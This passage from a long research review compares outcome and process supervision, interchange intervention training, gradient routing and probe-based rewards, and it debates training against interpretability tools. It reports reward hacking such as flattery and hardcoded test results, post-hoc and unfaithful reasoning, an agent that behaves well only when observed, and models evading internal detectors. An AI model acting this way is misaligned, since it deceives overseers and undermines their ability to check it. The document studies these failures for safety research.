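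The model also keeps an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. Its explanations could become misleading wherever the rater cannot check them. MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step, such as flattering a user or writing code that contains the expected test results instead of computing them.

MONA may also limit what a system can achieve. The training signal has to favour the most useful proposal over many that look sensible, and an overseer who can only recognise bad proposals cannot provide that signal. For example, someone who has not spent weeks debugging a program may be unable to tell which of fifty log files is worth reading next. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues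 think that learning such a move under MONA would be difficult, if not impossible. They propose the method for future systems whose strategies people cannot evaluate, and do not recommend it for today's systems.

These objections concern how much MONA achieves and its drawbacks. They do not undermine the narrower claim that a step receives no reward for setting up a later hack. The loan experiment supports that claim, though each application involved only two steps.

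### Rewarding the answer or the steps

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give a formal account of the difference between outcome and process supervision. A model passes through a series of states, s₁ to s_H, and takes an action in each. For a written solution, the state can be the question and everything written so far, and the action is the next step. Every action has a reward. Process data record all of these rewards:

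(s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …, s_H, a_H, r_H)

Outcome data record only their total:

(s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H, R), where R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H

If each step of a three-step solution scores 0 or 1 and only the total is recorded, a total of 2 does not show which step was bad.

Early experiments gave mixed evidence on how much this matters. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that outcome feedback was an efficient way to get correct final answers, but that process feedback, or an approximation of it, helped reduce mistakes in the reasoning.

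In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that process feedback could also improve the answers. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), they trained verifiers, models that estimate which of several candidate solutions is correct. A verifier trained on human judgements of every step improved performance by about 8% compared with one trained only on final answers. Because the judgements were used to train the verifier, the gain came from choosing better among solutions, and it is not evidence that the model writing them had changed its process.

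Jia and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, learning from outcome supervision is not much harder than learning from scores for each step. A learner can look for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, and then use them as if someone had scored each step. Similarly, a shopper who has lost the price labels cannot work out the prices from one bill, but can often do so from many bills for different baskets.

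The theorem applies to any policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated step rewards predict the policy's average total reward with an error of at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / N)

Here H is the number of steps, N is the number of recorded solutions, and M is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. C measures how well the data cover the policy. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that state to how often the policy that produced the data did. If everything else stays the same, quadrupling the number of steps makes the error bound eight times as large, and restoring the original bound takes 64 times as many solutions.

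The growth is much slower than in an analysis that compares whole solutions. Suppose a solution has twenty steps with two options at each, and the data come from random choices. A particular solution then appears about once in a million attempts. But each option appears half the time at its step, so C is 2 if the state records only the step number.

The guarantee may be weak for language models. If the state contains everything written so far, the last state and action identify the whole solution, and C can also reach a million. Standard guarantees for process supervision also depend on C, so this weakness is not specific to outcome supervision.

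Neither guarantee concerns which process a network learns. The theorem is about expected reward, and if only a correct final answer earns a reward, a solution with two errors that cancel out scores as well as a sound one. Penalising the errors would distinguish these solutions, but a policy is only a function from the text so far to the probabilities of the next step. Networks that compute that function in different ways have the same policy and earn the same rewards.

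### Better chess moves with worse analysis

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of supervision in chess, where a program can check most of the reasoning. They first fine-tuned language models on 10,000 analyses built from evaluations by Stockfish, a strong chess engine. Each analysis considered the three best moves in a position, estimated the chance of winning after each, and named the best.

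The researchers then used reinforcement learning on positions from chess puzzles. One version rewarded the chosen move and the correct format. The other also rewarded accurate claims in the analysis, giving more weight to the kinds of claim the model still got wrong. The table shows the results for two models with about eight billion weights each.

| Model and training | Found the best move | Average error in stated chances of winning (0 to 1) | Chose the move its own analysis rated highest |
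|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, fine-tuning only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3, then outcome rewards | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3, then outcome and step rewards | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama, fine-tuning only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama, then outcome rewards | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama, then outcome and step rewards | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

Outcome rewards greatly improved the moves but made the analysis worse. The Llama model contradicted its own analysis in nearly 70% of positions, and its stated chances of winning were less accurate than if it had written 50% every time. The Qwen model considered 1.65 distinct moves per position instead of 2.20, whereas with step rewards it considered nearly three.

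Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller model on school maths problems. Accuracy was 76% with or without step rewards. But with outcome rewards alone, 66% of the arithmetic statements in the reasoning were correct, and the final answer matched the reasoning's conclusion 62% of the time. With step rewards, these figures were 91% and 89%.

When a model plays good moves that its own analysis rates lower than others, something other than those ratings must be selecting the moves. The analysis may not select the moves in the model trained with step rewards either. That model could also pass the consistency check by choosing a move first and then giving it the highest chance of winning. The step rewards made the analysis much more accurate but hardly changed how often the model found the best move, as one might expect if the move depended little on the analysis.

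### Right verdicts for poor reasons

Step rewards had a larger effect on the answers in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of generative reward models. These are preference models that list their reasons before choosing between two answers. The researchers divided human experts' explanations into separate points and measured what share of these points appeared in a model's list.

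One user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both chose the same answer as the human expert. o3's reasons included that the other answer exceeded the limit and omitted the product's name, and they matched three of the expert's four points. o3-mini's reasons, which included the emoji and the clear labels, matched none. The best of the 19 models tested matched only about 40% of the points humans gave, on average.

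Training on verdicts alone reduced the share of human points that the researchers' own model matched from 25% to 21%. They then tried a combined reward:

reward = score for the reasons × score for the verdict

Because the two scores are multiplied, the model gets no reward for good reasons when its verdict is wrong. Training with this combined reward raised the share to 37%. For the larger of two models, it also raised the accuracy of verdicts on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, from 75.7% to 82.0%. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that did not follow from them.

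The measure compares a model's reasons with human explanations, so a sound reason that the expert did not mention earns no credit. The improvement in reasons barely carried over to creative writing, where the share rose only from 23.9% to 25.3% and a different group of people had supplied the explanations. Wang and colleagues call correct verdicts with poor reasons "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training to gain something later, but their experiments are evidence only of shortcuts.

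### Reasons written after the answer is settled

Wang and colleagues also classified faults in the reasons. After training on verdicts alone, the share of reasons that contained praise for one answer but no comparison with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the combined reward, it fell to 0.05%. They interpret the rise as a sign that the model often chooses a winner first and then praises it.

This is plausible, but a model that examined one answer carefully and neglected the other would write the same kind of praise before its verdict. The fall is no easier to interpret, since a model could also learn to write comparisons after choosing. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) states the general problem that we cannot verify whether a model's answer depended on the chain of thought it wrote first. Baines and colleagues found a particularly clear mismatch when a model quoted its charter and then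 chose the cheapest crew.

A developer can make a written step necessary by hiding everything else from the next step. Farquhar and colleagues did this in the loan experiment, where the model decided without access to the original application. The summary determined the decision, but partly through its tone, and a reader would miss that the tone mattered. So a reader can misunderstand which information the text passes on, even when the text is the only route from input to output.

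Scoring the text can also favour unfaithful explanations. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) examined cases in which a cue in the prompt, such as a set of examples with wrong answers, had changed a model's answer. A faithful response acknowledged the cue's influence. Reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, gave faithful responses more often than other models did. But GPT-4o, used as a reward model, preferred the unfaithful response 63% of the time for a Gemini reasoning model and 71% of the time for a Qwen one.

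GPT-4o was only a substitute for the reward models that developers use. Some of the prompts had also told the model not to be biased by the cue, so an admission could look like a failure to follow instructions. Even so, a scorer who wants good reasoning has an obvious reason to prefer a respectable argument to an admission that the answer came from a cue. Penalising unwanted reasoning text can change the text without changing the behaviour.

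### Training on the steps of a known algorithm

Developers can specify written steps most precisely when an algorithm for the task already exists. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly and colleagues used records of A*, a standard search method, to train models to find paths through mazes. A* keeps a list of squares it could explore next. For each square, it adds the length of the path there to an estimate of the remaining distance, and it explores the square with the lowest sum. Because every entry in the record has a fixed form, a program can check whether a written search is valid.

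Models trained on correct searches found more paths than models trained only on mazes and solutions, but they sometimes wrote an invalid search before a correct path. Stechly and colleagues also trained models on mazes paired with searches from other mazes. These models did about as well as those trained on correct searches, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar mazes.

If writing out a search of the wrong maze improves a model's answers, the improvement can't come from information about the right maze. It might come from extra computation, since a transformer runs through all its layers again for each token it writes. Better answers are therefore weaker evidence that a model is carrying out the search it writes, though models trained on correct searches may still use their content.

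Researchers have run similar tests on networks that do not write text. CLRS, a benchmark of 30 standard algorithms, provides "hints" that record an algorithm's intermediate states. The network is trained to predict both the hints and the final result, and the loss is the sum of the two errors. The hints have not reliably helped. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) reports that using them mostly lowered accuracy on inputs unlike the training data, and *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023) obtained competitive results without them.

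*From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) examines whether a network trained with hints follows the intended steps of insertion sort. The algorithm takes each number in turn and moves it left until it meets one that is no larger. In the sequence 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, the first three numbers are already in order, so the first to move is the 3, which passes the 6 and the 4 and stops after the 2.

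While a standard CLRS network trained for 1,000 updates, the error in its final result fell quickly, but the error in its hints hardly changed. The part of the trained network that normally reads out the result at the end was then applied after each earlier step. For 32 of 64 test sequences, each with 16 numbers, it produced a fully sorted list by step 4. Insertion sort itself needed 14 or 15 steps for every sequence.

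This test does not identify the network's method, and longer training might have improved the hints. But the network was not building up the answer in the order the hints described. It could pass information between every pair of numbers at each step, so it may have worked out several positions at once instead of inserting one number at a time.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos then built a more constrained network. Numbers could move only between neighbouring positions, and the network received the result of each comparison instead of having to learn it. After every step, it had to reduce its activity at each position to a four-bit code for that position's role, such as holding the number being inserted. One extra unit collected information from the whole sequence. After training only on sequences of 16 numbers, the network correctly sorted every test sequence of 64 and 128 numbers, and every role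 matched the algorithm's.

Even with these restrictions, the network needed one more training signal. It had to detect when each insertion was finished, and the extra unit had the information to do this. But when the researchers trained the network only on the roles and the values, it sorted none of the test sequences, even at the length it had trained on. It succeeded only when they also trained the extra unit directly to detect the end of an insertion. They had then supplied the comparisons, the roles and a label for when to stop, which is close to writing the sorting program themselves.

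## Specifying the internal computation directly

A developer can write a small program for the task, assign parts of the network to the program's variables, and train the network so that changing one of those parts changes its answer just as changing the corresponding variable would change the program's. Training the network to output the program's intermediate values doesn't ensure that its answer depends on them.

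### Swapping one remainder for another

For divisibility by 4, the program needs only one variable, R, between the number and the answer:

R = (10t + u) mod 4

answer = "yes" if R = 0, otherwise "no"

As before, t is the tens digit and u the units digit. The developer chooses a group of hidden units, H, to represent R. Nothing makes these units hold a remainder before training, which gives them that role through interchange interventions. An interchange intervention replaces part of the network's internal activity on the input it has to answer, called the base, with its activity on another input, called the source. For example, the base could be 316 and the source 514.

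1. Run the network on 514 and record the activity of H.
2. Run it on 316, but overwrite H with the recorded activity.
3. Make the same replacement in the program, so that R changes from 0, its value for 316, to 2, its value for 514.
4. Train the network to give the program's new answer, which is "no".

Without the replacement, the right answer for 316 is still "yes". A network that computes the remainder elsewhere and ignores H will answer "yes" both times, so it does well on the ordinary example but has a high loss on the altered one.

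Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced this method as interchange intervention training. For the divisibility program, its loss is

interchange loss = sum over all pairs (b, s) of Loss(P(b, R from s), N(b, H from s))

P is the program's answer for base input b when its variable R is set to the value it takes for source input s. N is the network's answer for b when H, the part of the network matched to R, is set to its activity for s. The loss can be cross-entropy or another measure of the difference between P and N. Its gradient flows back through the network's runs on both b and s, because N depends on both inputs. If this interchange loss is zero, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that every such replacement has the same effect on the program's answer as on the network's.

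A network can give the correct answer for every input and still fail this test. In Geiger and colleagues' smallest example, a network with two hidden units answers "true" only when both of its inputs are true. Each unit is supposed to carry one input, and the network answers "true" when the units add up to more than 1. The units hold 0.45 and 0.05 for (true, false), 0.05 and 0.50 for (false, true), and 0.50 and 0.55 for (true, true), so the answers are correct. But the first unit's value from (true, false) and the second's from (false, true) add up to only 0.95, so with these values swapped in, the network answers "false" where the program gives "true". Six of the 32 possible swaps went wrong. A single training update corrected all six without changing the network's answers when no values were swapped.

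How much of the process this training fixes depends on which variables the program contains. The divisibility program only checks whether R is zero, so units that held just "divisible" or "not divisible" would pass every swap. A more detailed program separates the two digits:

T = 2t mod 4

U = u mod 4

answer = "yes" if (T + U) mod 4 = 0, otherwise "no"

Copying T from 514 into 316 must now leave the answer at "yes", because both numbers have a tens digit of 1. Copying it from 524 must change the answer to "no". A network with one unit for each of the 100 endings would fail because it has no separate place for T. A network that finds its entry by row and column, like the grid in Davies's example, could pass. So could one that uses long division, because the remainder it carries past the tens digit is odd exactly when the tens digit is odd. The swaps therefore enforce a pattern of dependence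 that several different sequences of steps can share.

### What the swaps teach

Interchange training can also exclude shortcuts that fit all the labels. For example, a training set might include every kind of number with an even tens digit, but include numbers with an odd tens digit only if they end in an odd digit. The rule "yes if the last digit is 0, 4 or 8" fits every label in this set. If 528 is the base and 513 is the source, copying T changes the program's answer to "no", but a network that uses only the last digit still answers "yes" and has a high loss. In effect, the swap tests the network on 518, although no number ending in 18 occurs in training. The same method would not help with the training set used earlier, because every tens digit there is even, so T is always zero and copying it changes nothing.

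Geiger and colleagues tested this kind of generalisation with pictures of four handwritten digits in a grid. The answer is the top right digit if the top left digit is 0 to 3, the bottom left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom right digit if it is 7 to 9. In training, certain digits never appeared in certain positions, such as a 2 at the top right. The test pictures put those digits in those positions.

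| Training | Correct answers on test pictures | Swaps with the correct effect on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Labels, and naming each digit from its assigned units | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Labels, and new pictures made by swapping quarters | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Interchange training within each position only | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| Interchange training within and between positions | 93.9% | 94.9% |
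| The same, and naming each digit from its assigned units | 96.0% | 96.6% |

Training the assigned units to indicate each digit did not alone improve the test answers. The swaps worked only when they also moved activity from one position to another, which trained the network with a 2 at the top right. New pictures that provided similar training worked nearly as well, so this experiment is weak evidence that intervening inside the network was necessary.

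A test on the logical relation between two sentences better separates correct answers from correct internal computation. A BERT model trained on new examples made by swapping phrases answered perfectly, but swapping its internal states seldom had the right effect. With interchange training, both measures were close to 100% when the researchers assigned the variable to a suitable layer. The method was much less successful on a task that required a network to turn commands into movements on a grid. On directions it had not practised, the network was right 0.3% of the time, and 14.7% when it also had to name the intermediate values.

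*InterpBench* (2024) made the requirement stricter by also training the units without an assigned role to have no effect on the output. This stops a network from passing the swap tests while doing part of the computation in those units. The 85 small transformers in *InterpBench*, each based on a known program, passed both kinds of test on all their validation examples. But when *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the procedure to 30 more programs, 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's outputs on new inputs. Another program took too long to compile, which left eight usable pairs of program and network.

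*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied a related idea to language models that report on their own internal states. The researchers fine-tuned models to state, for instance, how active one of their own neurons had been on a given word. The reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's activity with a different value, the reports often did not change to match, especially for neurons in late layers at words well before the question. The models had learned to estimate the neuron's activity from other signals that usually accompanied it, which the paper calls causal bypass.

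They then added training examples in which they set the neuron to a random value and required the model to report that value:

loss = w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on inserted values) + β × (drift from the original model)

Here w and β are weights, and the last term keeps the model's ordinary predictions from changing too much. Training with this objective removed most of the bypass and made reports of natural values more accurate on unfamiliar text. The models could also report a neuron's activity at word positions they had not trained on, but not for neurons or layers they had not trained on. Tang and colleagues needed to know only which neuron should determine the report, and did not have to write out the steps from the neuron to the report.

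### Choosing where a network learns something

A developer who cannot write a program for a task may still want to keep some of what a network learns in one place. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, controls which parts of a network each training example can change. If a is a unit's activity and m is a number the developer chooses for that example, the method replaces a with

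a′ = m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

The function stop(a) returns a but blocks the gradient. So a′ always equals a, and the network's output stays the same, but the gradient through the unit is multiplied by m. When m is zero, the example causes no weight updates through that unit.

The researchers trained a network to compress pictures of digits into 32 numbers and then rebuild them. Digits 0 to 4 could influence only how the network learned the first 16 numbers, and digits 5 to 9 only the other 16. A penalty also kept the numbers small. A second decoder, given only the last 16 numbers, could rebuild 5 to 9 but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation does not happen by default. When the researchers trained an ordinary network on only half of the digits, its encoding still contained enough information to rebuild the other half.

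In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move to diamonds and avoid ghosts. The reward system could identify what the agent had reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which squares were observed. With ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid observed ghosts but go to unobserved ones nearby. With gradient routing, observed visits to diamonds updated one module and observed visits to ghosts updated another. The researchers then used only the diamond module. With observation at 5%, this agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with observation at 30%.

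The diamond module was useful even in unobserved episodes, which had no routing labels. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption. Once a module has learned something from labelled examples, it also helps with similar unlabelled ones, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. In a language model, they routed only the word "California" to one internal number, and that number also came to represent words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento".

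Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used routing throughout pretraining. They wanted to give different users models with different knowledge, for example with or without virology, without training each model separately. Each layer of their transformer has a large core module and a small extra module for each restricted subject. Text about virology runs through the core and the virology module. Training on this text always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the core. On general text, the core sometimes runs with a randomly chosen extra module, so that it learns to work with or without one. To remove a subject, the developer switches off its module.

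Roland and colleagues measured how much knowledge of a removed subject remained in a model by finding the share of ordinary training a standard model needs to reach the same loss. A score of 1 means that no knowledge was removed, and even a model that never saw the subject scores well above zero, because general language skills help with any text. When all the text was labelled, the modular model came close to matching separate models trained without the restricted subjects. This held for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, although the largest sizes had only one run each. The modular model used a fifth of the computation needed to train five separate models. When half of the labels were missing, it scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while models trained on filtered data scored 0.85. Filtering leaves unlabelled virology text in the general data, whereas absorption tends to draw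 it into the virology module.

Roland and colleagues write that the method places "no constraints on the representations learned within each partition". In the divisibility task, a developer could send all numbers with an odd tens digit to one module, but that module could still either store a table or compute a sum. Routing also cannot cleanly separate subjects that depend on the same knowledge. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive later training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

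### Rewards from a model's internal features

A network's internal activity can also supply a reward for training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used such a reward to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact. Checking long answers takes a lot of computation, because another model has to pick out each claim and search the web. To reduce this computation, they trained probes, small models that read the network's internal activity and estimate whether a claim is false.

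They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion weights, and took the labels for their probes from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. One probe marks the claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the model must decide in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes score retractions and corrections, and the reward is

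reward = legibility × relevance × probe's score

The original Gemma model judges legibility and relevance by reading the text. After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Ten percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims, and 13 from its retractions and corrections. The other 35 came from inserting those retractions and corrections while the model was still answering, which made it more careful in the rest of the answer. The same monitoring and insertions reduced the original model's hallucinations by roughly 31% without reinforcement learning, so training accounts for only part of the 58% reduction.

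The trained model averaged 63.4 claims per answer without insertions, against 63.6 for the original, so it did not improve by making fewer claims. Using the probes to choose among 256 candidate corrections gave success rates nearly 15 percentage points higher than using Gemma's written scores, so Prasad and colleagues could not have obtained the same reward just by asking Gemma for its opinion. They estimate that the rewards for 300 steps cost about $3,800 in computing, against about $344,000 with Gemini as the judge. But Gemini also judged the final results, so any systematic errors it makes could have affected both the training and the evaluation. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

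During training, the reward probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. The reward therefore depended only on that text, so the experiment did not specify the trained model's internal computation. The trained model also could not raise its reward by changing only its internal representations. To game the probes, it would have had to write text that misled the frozen copy.

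### The dispute over training on internals

In February 2026, Goodfire's plans led AI safety researchers to argue about whether developers should use model internals in training at all. Co-founder Tom McGrath set out the plans in the company's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He complains that developers train models by guess and check, finding out what a model learned only afterwards. They can either accept any algorithm that gives the right outputs or write the program by hand. McGrath wants to explore the options in between, where a developer can "specify more than just the input-output behaviour".

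McGrath's example is a set of maths solutions written in the style of a pirate. Ordinary training on them teaches a model both maths and pirate speech. Interpretability tools can split the gradient from each example into labelled parts, such as arithmetic or pirate speech, and a developer could then choose which to keep. A language model working from a constitution might eventually make these choices for every example. McGrath warns that simply deleting the pirate part fails, because the model learns another way to represent what is in the data. He recommends methods that do not "fight" gradient descent, but does not explain the one he has in mind for this case.

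The main objection is that these methods could undermine testing. Many safety researchers hope to use interpretability to check a finished model for deception or hidden goals. That check is informative only if training has not optimised the model to pass it, just as an exam is less informative if the students practised on the same questions. If developers train against a detector and the warning signs disappear, they can't tell whether the problem has gone or has only become harder to see. Critics also feared that Goodfire would sell such methods to the leading AI companies, and that those companies would adopt anything that seemed to work unless somebody first proved it harmful.

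McGrath accepts that models can learn to evade an internal detector while keeping the behaviour it is meant to detect. He says the frozen copy in the hallucination work avoided this, and that developers could train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. The training tools would have to use little compute, but the tests could be slow and thorough because they run only once. He acknowledges that the two sets of tools may share assumptions, which would make them less independent.

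The hallucination results partly support him. When Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model instead of the frozen copy, the probes were just as good at choosing corrections. But they tested only one behaviour in one fairly small model. They also reused the probes from training, so the test does not show whether an independent tool would still work.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to the critics that training on a model's internals is a normal and reasonable area of safety research. All training optimises some imperfect measure of what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle to allow this for outputs but not for internals. Some requirements may be easier to express in terms of internals, such as that a model should act for the right reasons and not because it has noticed a test. Nanda thinks researchers should test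 whether training against one interpretability tool makes the others less reliable. He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final test that critics want to protect.

Nanda worries more about retraining a probe repeatedly during training than about using a fixed one, because retraining may push a model toward representations that no probe can read. He is more hopeful about methods that steer a model toward one of two ways of fitting the same data, as concept ablation fine-tuning tries to do. Gradient descent tends to find the solution that is easiest to reach, so such a method only has to make the unwanted solution harder to reach than the wanted one. If only the unwanted solution fits the data, the method has to hold up against every way training could get around it.

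Nanda and his critics also disagree about how soon this will matter. He expects the leading companies to avoid such methods for now because they would complicate training systems that are expensive to disrupt. One critic replied that adding a probe's score to reinforcement learning would take a few days' work. If so, companies could adopt the method before anyone does the research Nanda wants. That possibility is a reason for caution about deployment and makes the research more urgent.

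### Knowing an acceptable process in advance

All these methods require the developer to know something about an acceptable process before training. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) observes that in interchange training, the researcher supplies the program or the proposed match between program and network. The choice of match matters too. In the four-digit task, Geiger and colleagues found that each variable had to be assigned to the part of the layer directly above its picture, and that layers near the output did not work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) likewise notes that different matches can give different results.

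At one extreme, the developer knows the whole computation. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) sets all 280 weights of a small transformer by hand and proves that it correctly evaluates Boolean expressions, which combine true and false values. Gradient routing requires much less knowledge, because the developer only has to specify which examples belong together and which part of the network should learn from them.

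*Patterning* (2026) starts with a desired internal structure and works out which training data should produce it. It estimates how measurements of that structure respond to small changes in the data, then calculates the smallest change that should move the measurements to the desired values. The developer has to know which measurements distinguish a good structure from a bad one, but doesn't have to assign a role to each unit.

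A developer can also copy a process without being able to write it down. *CAuSE* (2025) trains a model to explain a classifier's decisions, using interchange training so that the model mirrors the classifier's internal process. The training guarantees only that the two match, so a faithful copy of a classifier that relies on surgical ink will rely on it too. Someone still has to judge whether the original process is acceptable.

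However, the developer does not need to know the whole process. Geiger and colleagues' program for the four digits took the digits' labels as given and specified only how the top-left digit selects the answer. The network was free to recognise the handwritten digits in any way that worked.

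## Checking which process a trained system uses

A developer can require a particular process only if someone can tell whether the finished network follows it. Interchange training allows a partial check, because the developer chose the program and the matching units beforehand and can run new swaps on them. For most networks, nobody has chosen a program or matching units. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn" in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal activity to work out how it produces its answers.

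A natural standard for an explanation of how a network produces its answers is that it predicts those answers and passes interchange interventions. Meeting this standard would settle which process the network uses if only one explanation could meet it.

### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this as "at least one is true, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas for XOR that combine AND, OR and negation to a depth of at most three.

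One way to explain such a network is to find a circuit, a part that gives all the right answers on its own, and then interpret each unit in the circuit as a logic gate. The XOR network contained 85 such circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for groups of units that behave like its variables under interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms, and the network matched both under every intervention. After discarding redundant variants, they still had 159 ways to match the algorithms to the units.

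A simplified case shows how the extra interpretations arise. Suppose one hidden unit holds the number of true inputs (0, 1 or 2) and another is active only when both inputs are true. The first unit is an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. The AND interpretation fails here because both units would represent AND, and neither would distinguish one true input from none. But if the network has a spare copy of the counting unit, either copy can be an AND gate as long as the other is an OR gate, which raises the number of consistent interpretations from one to three.

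As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches under swaps rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

Nobody can list every explanation of a large network, so these counts do not carry over directly. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This suggests that the problem exists in real models, though perhaps to varying degrees.

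### Matching any algorithm to a network

A variable may also be spread across many units instead of occupying a few. To look for it, researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activity as a new list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers between two inputs, reverse the map, and let the network finish its computation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, this test excludes almost nothing. Any algorithm for a task can then pass as a description of any network that solves the task, provided that four further assumptions hold:

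- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as strings of text do.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.

Suppose that a network in the divisibility task looks up the last two digits in a table, but a researcher claims that it does long division. If a layer still contains the whole number, a complicated enough map can compute the long-division remainder from it and put that remainder in one place on the new list. After a swap, the reversed map can produce a state from which the network gives the answer that long division requires. The network then passes the test even though the map did the division.

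Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks which of the two names is repeated and answers with the other. With a flexible map, language models with 31 to 410 million random weights matched this algorithm on 100% of swaps. These untrained models have no method for the task, so a perfect score in this setting is not evidence of one.

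The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but a search may not find it. In another task, the score for one proposed algorithm stayed near 50% even with the flexible maps, apparently because the maps were still not powerful enough. The score was low when the test sentences used names that the researchers had not used to fit the map.

Philosophers faced an older version of this problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts early proposals that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states. "Triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers responded by requiring the system's parts to affect one another in the same pattern as the computation's parts. Interchange interventions test for this kind of causal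 pattern, so Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that even a causal requirement can be too weak if it places no limits on the mapping.

### Restricting the mapping or accepting several descriptions

One reply is to allow only simple maps. Linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect a layer's activity, came close to a perfect score on the names task only when the model had finished training. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe a network stores the relevant information linearly. Without such a reason, they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Interchange training is even stricter, because it doesn't involve searching for a map afterwards.

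Simple maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable a researcher is looking for. In one example, information about the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Another safeguard is to test the mapping on new kinds of input. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that questions about which computation a system performs are best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. The low score on new names supports this view, since a mapping that works only for the names used to fit it has probably memorised them.

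Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the smallest explanation that passes is enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation for having one extra unit. In their experiments, selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, maintain that a network does have one underlying explanation, made up of its own computations and representations. They call a proposed explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activity at each layer. This rules out an explanation that only gets the outputs right. But the intermediate values in long division are remainders, so someone must still specify how the network's activations would represent them, which brings back the choice of mapping.

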